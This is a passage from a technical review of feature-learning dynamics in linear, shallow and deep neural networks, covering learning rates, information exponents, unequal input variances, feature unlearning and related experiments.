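The advantage of feature learning shrinks as the number of relevant features grows. For equal strengths, feature learning needs about dr samples, which approaches d² as r approaches d. For strengths that decay slowly, the proven bound can exceed d². With α = ¼, this happens when r is larger than d^0.8, or about 1,600 features for d = 10,000. In that range, the theorem does not show that feature learning needs less data, although the conjectured count of dr would still be below d² for r less than d.

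### Depth lowers the largest usable learning rate

Comparing networks of different depths under gradient flow can also be misleading. Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks whose weights point in the right directions from the start. Under gradient flow with a fixed learning rate, the time to learn a feature goes to zero as the number of layers grows, because all the layers change at once and their contributions to the product of their weights add up.

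The curvature grows at the same rate. For a network with L weight matrices and a feature of strength s, the largest second derivative at the solution is L s^(2−2/L), so for large L the best learning rate falls like 1/(Ls²). The two effects cancel, and the number of training steps approaches a finite limit as L goes to infinity. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers, counting the input and output layers, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and searched for the best learning rate at each depth. As depth increased, the training time levelled off and the best rate fell in inverse proportion to the depth.

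The number of extra steps has a finite limit, but that limit can be large. It is proportional to s/u_0, where u_0 is the feature's initial strength in the network's output. By these formulas, with s = 1 and u_0 = 0.001, an infinitely deep network needs about 70 times as many steps as a network with one hidden layer. The result concerns only how fast the weights grow.

### Oscillation above the limit

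Experiments on deep networks have found that training often continues to work at learning rates η near or above the limit set by curvature. The largest second derivative of the loss, called the sharpness, rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. The loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. It does not occur in gradient flow, which has no step size and therefore no threshold at 2/η.

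*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear version. If the learning rate η is slightly above 2 divided by the sharpness at the solution, the strength of the leading feature in the network's output alternates between one value below the correct strength and one above it. The directions stay fixed, and weaker features can still converge. As η increases further, the cycle becomes longer, then the oscillation becomes chaotic, and finally training diverges.

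In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a three-layer network learns features of strengths 10, 9.5 and 9. The sharpness formula predicts that the strongest feature begins to oscillate at a learning rate of η = 0.0309, the second at 0.0331 and the third at 0.0356. Their simulations agreed with these ranges. When features oscillate, training no longer reduces to gradient flow, but a separate discrete equation still describes each feature's strength. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the weights are already aligned, so they do not show that a larger η speeds up alignment.

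Oscillation also changes the balance between layers. Consider one aligned feature in a two-layer network, with weights of size p in the first layer and q in the second, and let e = s − pq be the remaining error. Under gradient flow, the difference q² − p² never changes. A step of gradient descent replaces p with p + ηeq and q with q + ηep, which multiplies the difference by exactly

1 − η²e².

With a small learning rate, the error vanishes after a number of steps of order 1/η, so together the factors change the difference by only order η. If the weights instead oscillate forever, the error never vanishes, and the difference can decay to zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this for deeper networks. The oscillating weights approach the balanced solution, which also has the lowest sharpness, so gradually lowering η afterwards lets training settle there.

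### Step size can decide which solution training finds

With unlimited data and enough neurons, every perfect solution computes the same function, so the learning rate can affect only how the weights represent that function. When there are fewer samples than input coordinates, many functions fit the data, and the learning rate can also affect which one training finds.

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that represents each coefficient of a linear function as a product u_iv_i. The target has only a few non-zero coefficients. Initially, u_i² − v_i² equals 2α_0² for every coordinate, where α_0 sets the size of the initial weights. Under gradient flow, a small α_0 leads to solutions with few large coefficients, while a large α_0 leads to a lazy solution spread over many coefficients.

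Each finite step multiplies u_i² − v_i² by 1 − η²g_i², where g_i is the i-th component of the gradient with respect to the coefficients. Even and colleagues prove that training ends approximately where gradient flow would have ended from correspondingly smaller initial weights. The learning rate therefore acts like a change in the initial weights that can differ between coordinates.

This difference between coordinates explains why large steps can help or hurt. Gradients from single examples are spread fairly evenly over all coordinates, so SGD reduces the effective initial weights almost uniformly and favours sparse solutions. The full gradient is largest on the few coordinates that the target uses, so full-batch gradient descent reduces the effective initial weights most on those coordinates, which makes it less likely to recover them.

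In an experiment with 20 samples, 30 coordinates and three non-zero coefficients, a larger learning rate lowered the test error of SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent. Both effects became much stronger just below the learning rate at which training diverges. Even and colleagues prove convergence only for smaller learning rates, and they rely partly on simulations to explain why the gradients keep these shapes throughout training.

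### Label noise can end lazy training

Random errors in the target outputs can also keep changing the balance between layers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide linear network with one output. The hidden weight vectors start with length about one and the output weights start very small, which normally leads to lazy training. At each step, the algorithm randomly adds +σ or −σ to the target output.

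For a hidden neuron with weight vector w and output weight b, a training step on the example x changes |w|² − b² by

η²e²[b²|x|² − (w·x)²],

where e is the error including the added noise. If the network is much wider than its input, b² is tiny and the bracket is usually negative. The hidden weights therefore shrink on average, by a squared length of order η²σ² per step. Without the added noise, e would go to zero and the shrinking would stop.

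Zhang and colleagues prove that all hidden neurons leave the lazy regime after about √(log m)/(σ²η²√m) steps, up to a constant factor. In this model, doubling the learning rate cuts the number of steps to a quarter, so feature learning starts sooner. Measured in flow time, which is ηk after k steps, the lazy phase grows like 1/η as η shrinks, so the transition never happens under gradient flow. Once the weights are small, they turn towards the target in a time proportional to log(1/η), much as they do from small initial weights.

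The proof does not connect the two phases completely. Leaving the lazy regime means only that a neuron has moved by more than 1/√m, which is a very small distance in a wide network. Zhang and colleagues prove the much larger shrinkage needed for the second phase only in a simplified model, where the output weights jump at random among three values. They analyse the second phase without label noise. Their main conditions also require the learning rate η to be at most C⁻⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C, which is about 10⁻²⁹ even for C = 2.

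Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern at ordinary learning rates. In simulations of the linear network, the hidden weights first shrank and then aligned. They also trained a WideResNet, a deep image classifier, on 64 images. Without label noise, its loss followed that of its linear approximation, as in lazy training. With noise, the two losses diverged and the first-layer weights shrank. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that computes each gradient at slightly perturbed weights, also made the network depart from its linear approximation, although they have no theorem for that method.

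## Targets and data for which alignment is not logarithmic

With squared activations, the pull towards a feature is proportional to the student's current overlap with it, so a tiny overlap grows exponentially and becomes large in time of order log d. For other targets, the initial pull is stronger or weaker. Inputs with unequal variances slow the later stages of training, and when both layers are trained, the network can lose alignment it had gained.

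### The information exponent

Hermite polynomials are the natural building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable z. The first four are

He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The average product of any two different Hermite polynomials He_i is zero, so a function σ(z) has a unique expansion c_0 + c_1He_1 + c_2He_2 + … . The information exponent k is the order of the first non-zero term after the constant.

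ReLU and the sigmoid have exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2. He_3 = z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but z³ has exponent 1 because it equals He_3 + 3He_1. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives a less obvious example, z² exp(−z²), which has exponent 4.

To see why the exponent matters, let the teacher be σ(θ·x) and the student a single neuron σ(w·x), with both vectors of length one. Their overlap is q = θ·w, so the alignment is q². The average of He_j(w·x)He_j(θ·x) is j! q^j, which makes the population loss

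2 Σ_j j! c_j² (1 − q^j).

Ben Arous and colleagues derived this formula in their 2020 study of online SGD. If w keeps length one, gradient flow gives

dq/dt = 2(1 − q²) Σ_j j · j! c_j² q^(j−1).

If only c_2 is non-zero, this is the logistic equation for q². In general, the lowest power of q dominates while q is small. With a suitable unit of time, the early equation is

dq/dt ≈ q^(k−1).

### Escape times

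A random neuron starts with an overlap q of about d^(−1/2). For k = 1, the pull does not depend on q, so the overlap becomes large in a time of order 1. For k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially and takes a time of (log d)/2 to become large. For k ≥ 3, the pull is much weaker at the start, and integrating the equation gives a time of about d^((k−2)/2)/(k − 2).

| Exponent k | Example | Escape time | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
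|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | constant | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | z² | (log d)/2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | √d | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Alignment time is therefore logarithmic when k = 2, the class that contains squared activations. Two-layer linear networks also take logarithmic time, but for a different reason. A linear target has exponent 1, and a single-layer model would align with it in a time of order 1. With two layers, each layer's small weights grow in proportion to the other's, which again produces exponential growth. With L layers, each layer's weights grow in proportion to the product of the other L − 1 layers' weights. This is the early equation with L in place of k, and it explains why deeper linear networks escape only after a time that is a power of their initial size.

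A larger exponent also makes training depend more on the random initialization. For k = 2, an unusually small starting overlap adds only a logarithmic delay. Starting at a tenth of the typical overlap multiplies the escape time by 10 for k = 3 and by 100 for k = 4. For k = 3, the sign of the overlap also matters, because the pull q² is positive on both sides of zero and a neuron with a negative overlap drifts up to zero and stalls there. Under gradient flow, this happens in half of all random starts.

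Online SGD slows down further because the learning rate has to shrink along with the pull. The noise still lowers the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/2 per step, but the pull now raises it by a fraction of only ηq^(k−2). At q = d^(−1/2), the pull has a larger effect than the noise only if η is below about d^(−k/2). Dividing the escape time by this learning rate gives d^(k−1) steps and as many samples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove this count for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, that is 100 million samples for k = 3 and a trillion for k = 4.

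In simulations of z³ − 3z with 3,000 coordinates, runs from random starts received 90 million samples and used most of them in the initial search. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 received only 1.5 million samples and converged quickly.

The exponent describes the limit of large d, and a weak lower-order term in the target can remove the barrier to alignment. Suppose a target close to He_3 has a small linear part, so that dq/dt = ε + q². With ε = 0.001, escape takes about 39 time units at d = 10,000 and 48 at d = 1,000,000, compared with 100 and 1,000 without the linear part. Alignment is slow at every large d only if the target's lower-order terms are exactly zero.

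So far, the student has used the same activation as the teacher. *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks* (Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its ReLU neurons share one trainable weight vector and have fixed random biases, and the output weights have to learn the unknown function σ. The first phase of gradient flow, which trains only the shared vector, still takes time of order d^(k/2−1) up to logarithmic factors, as in the table. For k ≥ 3, the paper's guarantee requires about d^k training examples.

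### Reusing data can remove the barrier

The barrier depends on the algorithm as well as on the target. With squared error, the desired output y appears in each gradient only multiplied by a function of x, so online SGD depends on y only through averages of such products. A different function of y may have a smaller exponent than y itself. For example, if y = He_3(θ·x), then y² has exponent 2 and y³ has exponent 1.

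The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the output can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. An algorithm that uses such transformations can therefore learn polynomials quickly even when their information exponent is high.

Gradient descent can produce these transformations itself if it uses an example twice. The first step adds roughly ηyσ′(w·x)x to the weights. Since |x|² is about d, this shifts w·x by about ηd · yσ′(w·x). The second gradient is computed at the shifted value, so it contains terms in y², y³ and so on, multiplied by powers of ηd.

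*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proves that two steps on the same batch can be enough to learn directions of the target when the number of examples is proportional to d. A suitably trained network then gains a substantial overlap with every direction v for which the average of F(y)(v·x) is non-zero for some polynomial F. In simulations with 5,000 coordinates and batches of 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron picked up the direction of an He_3 target in two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a new batch.

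Neither method learned He_4. An even target gives the same output for x and −x, so no function of y is correlated with θ·x. Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps suffices for such targets in their setting. But full-batch gradient descent solves phase retrieval, which also has an even target, in a number of steps that grows with log d, given slightly more data.

The benefit of reusing data also depends on the learning rate η, because the higher powers of y are negligible when ηd is small. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) analyse an algorithm that takes two steps on each example, with different learning rates. As the first learning rate falls, the number of samples needed rises from about d^(k*−1) to d^(k−1), where k* is the generative exponent, but is always at least of order d. They also obtain a y² term without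 reusing data, by updating the output weights at a sufficiently large learning rate before updating the hidden weights.

Gradient flow on a fixed data set reuses every example continuously but takes infinitely small steps, and it is unclear whether it also overcomes the barrier. Dandi and colleagues expect it to. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known bounds on the data it needs still depend on the information exponent. These are upper bounds, so gradient flow may need less data. With the population loss there is no data to reuse, so the escape times in the table still apply.

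### Targets with several features

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and revised in February 2026) extends the argument to several features. The target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number r of features. Zhang and colleagues prove that training takes about d² operations, up to factors smaller than any power of d. Like the sample count, this is near-optimal, because reading d samples takes d² operations.

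The algorithm first fixes the output weights at +1 or −1 and trains the hidden weights, which start extremely small, for T steps of full-batch gradient descent. It then draws new random biases and trains the output weights on a second data set.

During the first stage the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly influence one another. The activation has zero slope at the origin and behaves like a quadratic there. Zhang and colleagues also choose the weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, so that it cancels the old weights completely. Each step therefore replaces w by a multiple of Mw, where

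M = (1/n) Σ_i g(y_i) x_ix_iᵀ

and g(y) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, taken at output zero. This is the power method again, but without the identity matrix that preserves most of the old weights in ordinary small steps.

With unlimited data, a single step would move every neuron into the span of the features, because the average of M maps every vector into that span. With n examples, sampling noise gives the irrelevant directions eigenvalues of about √(d/n). Repeated multiplication by M suppresses these directions, but it also turns all neurons towards the strongest feature, so training must stop before the neurons lose the weakest one.

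Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest of the r feature eigenvalues. The algorithm needs about d^(1+1/T)κ² samples to suppress the noise in T steps, and about dT²κ^(2T) log d samples to preserve the weakest feature. Balancing the two sample counts gives T ≈ √(log d/log κ), which rounds up to four steps when κ = 2 and d = 10,000.

The leftover factors are large at realistic sizes. The sample count in the theorem is

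Cκ²(log d)² d^(1+2√(log κ/log d)).

Even with C = 1 and κ = 2, the count falls below d² only when d exceeds about 200,000. "Near-optimal" therefore describes how the count grows as d tends to infinity, and the proof is of little use for a network with a few thousand inputs.

The most restrictive condition is that the average of M must have a positive eigenvalue for every feature. With squared error, g(y) is proportional to y, so the target needs a suitable second-order Hermite term in every feature direction. These are the same targets for which the flow time was already logarithmic. Other losses transform y and can reveal features that squared error misses. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its derivative caps large values of y.

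Zhang and colleagues tested this on a target proportional to He_4(x_1) + He_4(x_2), using inputs with at most 500 coordinates. With squared error, no neuron aligned with either feature, even at 80 samples per coordinate. With the Huber loss, alignment rose from near zero to near one at around 20 samples per coordinate.

### Targets that remain hard

The theorem excludes targets that a network has to learn in stages, which Zhang and colleagues call generative staircases. For these targets, no single transformation of the output reveals all the features, and some features become detectable only after the network has found others. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method extends to them.

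A generative exponent k* above 2 is a more basic obstacle. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the example z² exp(−z²), which has k* = 4, and no transformation of the output makes it easier to learn. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work shows that efficient algorithms need about d^(k*/2) samples, or d² here. This lower bound applies only to algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, though that class is broad.

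*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes such targets as extremely fine-tuned. For example, the second-order Hermite coefficient of z² exp(−cz²) vanishes for c = 1 but for no other positive c. For every other positive c, the information exponent is 2 and the escape time is logarithmic.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Real data rarely have equal variance in every direction. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studies phase retrieval with independent Gaussian coordinates whose variances follow a power law. The variance v_i of coordinate i is proportional to i^(−p), with p > 1, and the variances sum to 1. The target is (u·x)², where u is a random vector whose coordinates are typically of equal size, scaled so that u·x has variance 1. The student is a single neuron, (w·x)².

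The loss still depends on only two numbers, the weighted overlap h_1 = Σ v_iw_iu_i and the weighted size s = Σ v_iw_i². But each weight obeys

dw_i/dt = 4v_i(1 − 3s)w_i + 8v_ih_1u_i,

and the extra factor v_i prevents the two numbers from forming a closed system. The derivative of h_1 involves h_2 = Σ v_i²w_iu_i, the derivative of h_2 involves h_3, and so on. With equal variances, h_2 is just a multiple of h_1 and the chain stops immediately. With unequal variances, Braun and colleagues have to analyse an infinite hierarchy of equations.

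The early phase is still tractable, because s is small and the equations are nearly linear. A solution that grows like exp(ρt) must satisfy

1 = 8 Σ_i v_i²u_i²/(ρ − 4v_i).

The overlap h_1 starts near d^(−1/2) and grows exponentially, so it becomes large after a time of order log d. Unequal variances can therefore speed up the escape, but they do not remove the logarithm. The equation for ρ implies that the growth rate lies between 4v_1 and 12v_1. A steeper power law raises v_1, which for large d is 0.38 at p = 1.5 and 0.61 at p = 2.

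This speed-up depends partly on fixing the total variance. The largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to v_1, up to a constant factor. At that rate, full-batch gradient descent escapes in order log d steps whether the variances are equal or unequal.

Convergence after the escape is much slower. With equal variances, h_1 comes within ε of 1 in a time of order log(1/ε). With the power law, Braun and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

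ε^(−2p/(p−1)) log(1/ε)

for ε not too small compared with d^(−(p−1)/2). For p = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 23,000, apart from a constant.

The proven bound may be pessimistic. Late in training, each weight w_i approaches its target u_i at a rate of about 8v_i, so by time t the student has learned roughly the first J = (8v_1t)^(1/p) coordinates. The remaining coordinates account for a fraction of about J^(1−p) of the variance. Setting this fraction to ε gives a time of order ε^(−p/(p−1)), which is the square root of the proven bound, ignoring its logarithm, but is still a power of 1/ε rather than logarithmic.

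The ordinary alignment, which weights all coordinates equally, takes even longer and approaches 1 only after a time of order d^p. Once the network has learned the first J coordinates, this alignment is only about J/d. For p = 2, d = 10,000 and t = 100, the estimate gives J ≈ 22. Those 22 coordinates contain about 97 percent of the input variance, so the loss is already small, but the alignment is only about 0.002. Unlike in silent alignment, where the weights turn before the loss falls, most of the turning here happens after the loss has fallen, in directions that hardly affect the output.

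Simulations of gradient descent on the population loss with p = 2 and 10,000 coordinates showed the same three phases: a fast escape, slow convergence of h_1 and s, and then gradual learning of the low-variance coordinates. The theory covers gradient flow with Gaussian inputs, and Braun and colleagues leave its extension to SGD open. The long last phase also depends on the target. If u had components only along high-variance coordinates, little would remain to be learned after the loss had fallen.

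### Alignment that does not last

In the exactly solved models, alignment with the strongest feature never decreases. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study a network that can align with its only feature and then lose that alignment. They credit Montanari and Urbani with identifying this effect, called feature unlearning, in 2025.

The teacher is Σ_k c*_kHe_k(z), with z = θ·x, and the student's activation is Σ_k c_kHe_k. Online SGD trains both layers with large batches and rescales the hidden weight vectors to a fixed length after every step. All output weights start at the same positive value. In the limit of many neurons, every neuron then has the same overlap q with the feature and the same output weight b. The directions perpendicular to θ average out across neurons, leaving the output

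b Σ_k c_kq^kHe_k(z).

Half the mean squared error is therefore ½ Σ_k k!(c*_k − bc_kq^k)², apart from noise. Define S(q) = Σ_k k! c*_kc_kq^k and T(q) = Σ_k k! c_k²q^(2k). Imai and colleagues obtain the coupled equations

dq/dt = ½b(1 − q²)[2S′(q) − bT′(q)],

db/dt = S(q) − bT(q).

They assume that c*_1c_1 is positive, so the target has information exponent 1 and the overlap leaves zero without a long wait. In their simulations q changes quickly while b hardly moves, until the bracket in the first equation vanishes. After that, the pair drifts slowly along the curve b = 2S′(q)/T′(q). On its first branch, where b falls as q rises, the direction of the drift depends on the sign of

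S(q)T′(q) − 2S′(q)T(q).

If this is positive, b grows and q shrinks. If it is negative, q grows.

For small q, the product bq stays close to c*_1/c_1 along the curve, which gives the network the correct linear term. The network's quadratic term is proportional to c_2q, so if c_2 and c*_2 have opposite signs, it has the wrong sign for every positive q. Gradient descent then reduces the error by shrinking q and increasing b, which preserves the linear term and removes the quadratic one. The network becomes a linear approximation to the target, and its hidden weights no longer point towards the feature.

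For example, suppose the student's activation is He_1 + He_2 and b starts at 1. If the teacher is He_1 + ½He_2, the overlap q rises to about 0.67 and then settles at 0.5, with b = 2. The network then reproduces the teacher exactly. A perfect fit does not require q = 1 because the outputs of many partly aligned neurons can add up to the teacher.

If the teacher is He_1 − ½He_2, the overlap quickly rises to about 0.3, then falls to 0.1 by roughly t = 280 and to 0.05 by t = 2,400. Halving it again takes about eight times as long, consistent with the t^(−1/3) decay that Imai and colleagues prove for this case. The loss keeps falling, from about 0.59 at the peak overlap to 0.36 when the overlap is 0.1, so the loss alone would not show that the overlap is shrinking.

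In general, the sign of the first non-linear term that teacher and student share determines the outcome near q = 0. But if the student has a non-linear term of sufficiently low order that the teacher lacks, it unlearns regardless of the sign. The initial output weight also matters when the slow drift changes direction somewhere along the curve. A large initial weight then places the network on the part that leads back to q = 0, while a smaller one can avoid it.

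The failure also depends on the output weights starting with the same sign. In the second example, starting at b = −1 instead of 1 leads to q = −0.5 and b = −2, which fits the teacher exactly. The network can therefore represent the target, but loses the feature when it starts at b = 1. These two equations do not describe ordinary networks, whose output weights start with both signs.

Imai and colleagues prove that unlearning occurs in the limit where q moves infinitely faster than b. They support this separation of speeds mainly with simulations. They also trained finite networks of 500 and 1,000 neurons on 10,000-dimensional inputs, using the symmetric starting weights. Over 10,000 steps, the overlap gradually declined while the output weights grew, as the equations predict.

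## Experiments on nonlinear and deep networks

Most of the simulations described so far checked a calculation on networks that satisfy its assumptions. Harder tests use other activations, more layers or real data. In these tests, alignment as defined here is often uninformative because the network is wider than its input, or impossible to compute because the true features are unknown. Researchers therefore measure related quantities, such as the timing of drops in the loss or the rank of the weight changes. Agreement between these measurements and the theory's predictions supports the theory only indirectly.

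### A tanh network and the formula for linear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve with the training of a small nonlinear network. It had one hidden layer of 32 neurons with tanh activation, which is almost linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1. The training set had 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. A random process on a binary tree with five levels generated these features, so that patterns on nearby branches shared most of them.

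A nonlinear network has no single matrix whose modes can be tracked, so Saxe and colleagues computed the correlations between the inputs and the network's current outputs, and measured how much of each target mode they contained. The formula for linear networks approximated the resulting curves reasonably well, but the simulated networks reached half strength later than it predicts. They measured this delay as a fraction of the predicted time, over 100 random starts, and attributed it to competition between the modes and to the flattening of tanh.

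The task was favourable. Orthogonal inputs satisfy the whitening condition, and a linear network with 32 hidden neurons can fit 32 orthogonal patterns exactly, so the task does not require a nonlinear activation. With as many neurons as patterns, random hidden weights also span every direction in which the inputs vary. The comparison therefore tests how the strengths of the modes grow, but not how a network finds a few features among many directions. Saxe and colleagues warn that the good match probably depends on the problem.

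### Idle neurons turn, active neurons grow

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the saddle-to-saddle picture into an algorithm that predicts when the loss drops and by how much. The algorithm applies to two-layer networks that start from small weights and have an activation function that is zero at zero.

The algorithm divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which produce the network's output. Let θ be the list of all weights of one dormant neuron, including its output weights. Its utility U is the average product of the neuron's output, computed with θ rescaled to length one, and the error that the active neurons leave. The neuron turns in the direction that raises its utility, at a speed proportional to |θ|^(κ−2), while its length obeys

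d|θ|/dt = κ|θ|^(κ−1)U.

Here κ is the number of weights that multiply one another in the neuron's output. With a trained output weight, κ is 2 for a linear neuron and 3 for a neuron with a squared activation.

Dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so each one turns and grows independently until the first reaches length one. That neuron joins the active group, and the active neurons then minimise the loss together while the others stay dormant. The remaining error gives the dormant neurons new utilities, and the cycle repeats.

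The equation for the length also gives the waiting time. For κ = 2, a neuron with initial weights θ_0 activates when the accumulated value of κU reaches the familiar log(1/|θ_0|). For κ = 3, the threshold is 1/|θ_0| − 1. If the initial length is 0.01, the threshold is 4.6 for κ = 2 and 99 for κ = 3. Turning is also slower for small neurons when κ = 3, because its speed is proportional to |θ|. Turning and growing therefore no longer have separate time scales, much as in linear networks with more than two layers.

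Kunin and colleagues apply the algorithm to four kinds of network. They prove that for diagonal linear networks, which represent each coefficient as a product of two weights, it gives the exact sequence of saddles and waiting times as the initial weights shrink to zero. They conjecture the same for ordinary two-layer linear networks, even when the inputs have unequal variances and their covariance does not share its directions with the target. Under this conjecture, a network that has learned k features holds the best fit of rank k, and the next feature it learns is the strongest singular direction of the correlation between the remaining error and the inputs. Simulations with power-law variances matched this prediction well. The third network is a simplified transformer, described below.

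The fourth task is addition modulo 20, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 15 + 8 = 3. The network has squared activations and trained output weights. It receives each number a as a template, a fixed list of 20 values, shifted cyclically by a places. It should output the template shifted by the sum of the two numbers.

Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights form cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency. Once the network has learned that frequency, the next strongest takes its place. In their example, the template consists of three waves with Fourier coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, and their formula gives a loss that falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The bound on the waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so for the same starting size, halving the coefficient makes the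 bound eight times as long.

A simulated network with 18 neurons learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical run of the algorithm from the same initial weights closely matched the network's behavior. The neurons formed groups, each tuned to one frequency. In the quadratic model with fixed output weights, by contrast, the neurons of a perfect student need not point along any feature. To simplify their analysis of the frequency example, Kunin and colleagues assume that a whole group of neurons activates at once. They also treat turning as instantaneous, so they obtain only lower bounds on the waiting times.

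They also list broader limits. There is no general proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow, and the method covers only two-layer networks. Loss curves in practice often have no visible steps, so the algorithm may apply only in particular regimes, but many small steps could also add up to a smooth curve.

### A few equations for ordinary shallow networks

*A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) proposes ordinary differential equations (ODEs) for more common activations. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a standard network of fully connected layers. The paper replaces the hidden layer with one trainable matrix followed by all products of its output coordinates. If the target contains only a few terms, a few numbers describe gradient flow in this substitute model.

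Let z_i be the i-th input coordinate, rescaled to variance one. For the linear target z_1, the quadratic target z_1² − 1 and the product z_1z_2, the reduced losses are

½(1 − cab)², ½(1 − ca²b)² and ½(1 − ca_1a_2b)².

The number a_i measures how strongly the first layer amplifies coordinate i, and b is the output weight of the term. The constant c depends on the activation and on the variances of the coordinates involved. Each a_i starts at 1/√d and b starts at zero.

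For the linear target, these are the equations of Saxe and colleagues again, with a and b in place of p and q. The learning time is about (1/c) log(2√(d/c)), so it grows with the logarithm of the input dimension. But here d enters through the initial size of the weights, not through a search for the right direction. For the quadratic targets, three factors multiply one another, and the times are powers of d instead:

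π√d/(2√2 c) for z_1² − 1, and π√d/(2c) for z_1z_2.

At equal c, the network should therefore learn the pure square √2 times as fast as the product.

To test these predictions, Turnbull and colleagues trained networks with 8,192 neurons on 100 Gaussian coordinates whose variances followed a power law. The activation was a smooth relative of ReLU, and each step used 4,000 new examples. For linear targets, the predicted learning times matched the measured ones very well, and the measurements also confirmed the factor of √2. The predictions were slightly off for quadratic targets on high-variance coordinates, plausibly because the derivation assumes that every coordinate's variance is small, while by their formula the first coordinate has about 12 percent of the total. They left out cubic targets because the predicted training times were too long.

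The equations also roughly reproduced the staircase-shaped loss for two targets whose terms build on one another. One was z_1 + z_1z_2, and the other had the product of the first three coordinates as an additional term. These runs used only two or three input coordinates and one random start each. Steps appeared only when the variances were very unequal, with a ratio of about 1,000 in the two-coordinate case. Turnbull and colleagues also report that the predictions worsened at smaller learning rates. This is puzzling, because a smaller learning rate should bring training closer to the gradient flow that the equations describe.

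The equations can match the loss without describing the neurons. The substitute model has no individual neurons, so it cannot represent a network in which a few become far more responsive than the rest. This happened to about 500 of the roughly 8,000 neurons on the target z_1² + z_2² − 2, and the loss fell earlier than predicted. On z_1 + z_1z_2, the neurons specialised mildly, but the loss still followed the equations.

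The derivation has gaps. An intermediate step freezes part of the hidden layer and uses a numerical factor that Turnbull and colleagues found by experiment but have not derived. The reduction also excludes some very simple targets, such as z_1 + z_2, for which the first layer's matrix does not stay diagonal. Turnbull and colleagues describe the agreement as a surprise, and their experiments do not establish how far it extends beyond low-order targets.

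### Silent alignment in ReLU networks and image classifiers

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks also adapt to the task before the loss falls. They measured the overlap between the neural tangent kernel and the labels, yᵀKy/(‖K‖|y|²), where K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples and y is the list of labels. The overlap doesn't depend on the kernel's overall size, and it is large when images with the same label are similar under the kernel.

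In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, this overlap settled at about t = 50, before the loss and the size of the kernel began to change at about t = 300. Kernel regression with the final kernel closely matched the trained network's predictions on new images, while regression with the initial kernel matched them poorly.

Other experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and WideResNet, a deep image classifier. The results depended on the data and the number of classes.

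| Network | Training data | Did alignment finish before the loss fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU | 1,000 whitened MNIST images, two classes | Yes |
| Two-layer ReLU, 100 neurons | 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Yes |
| WideResNet, 8 trainable layers | 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Yes |
| The same WideResNet | 100 unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, two classes | No |
| Deeper networks with ten outputs | Whitened MNIST | Less clearly |

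As in linear networks, if the data isn't whitened, the kernel keeps turning while the loss falls, so no single kernel describes the whole second phase. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed this by whitening CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. The closer the images were to fully whitened, the better the final kernel predicted the network's output. Even without whitening, it did far better than the initial kernel.

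Whitening removes a technical obstacle, but in these experiments it also erases the similarities between pictures of the same class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a training set of 100 or 1,000 images has far fewer images than input dimensions. Full whitening then makes the images practically orthogonal to one another and equally long. The positive results on photographs therefore come from inputs that lack these similarities, which are an important property of natural images.

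The WideResNet experiments also departed from the theory in ways that make them harder to interpret. Atanasov and colleagues trained the network with Adam, which adjusts the learning rate separately for each weight, so the kernel that governed training differs from the one they measured. They also gave the first layer much larger initial weights than the others, because small ones made training less stable and worsened the alignment. With this setup, the effect persisted as they added more layers.

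### Weight changes in transformers

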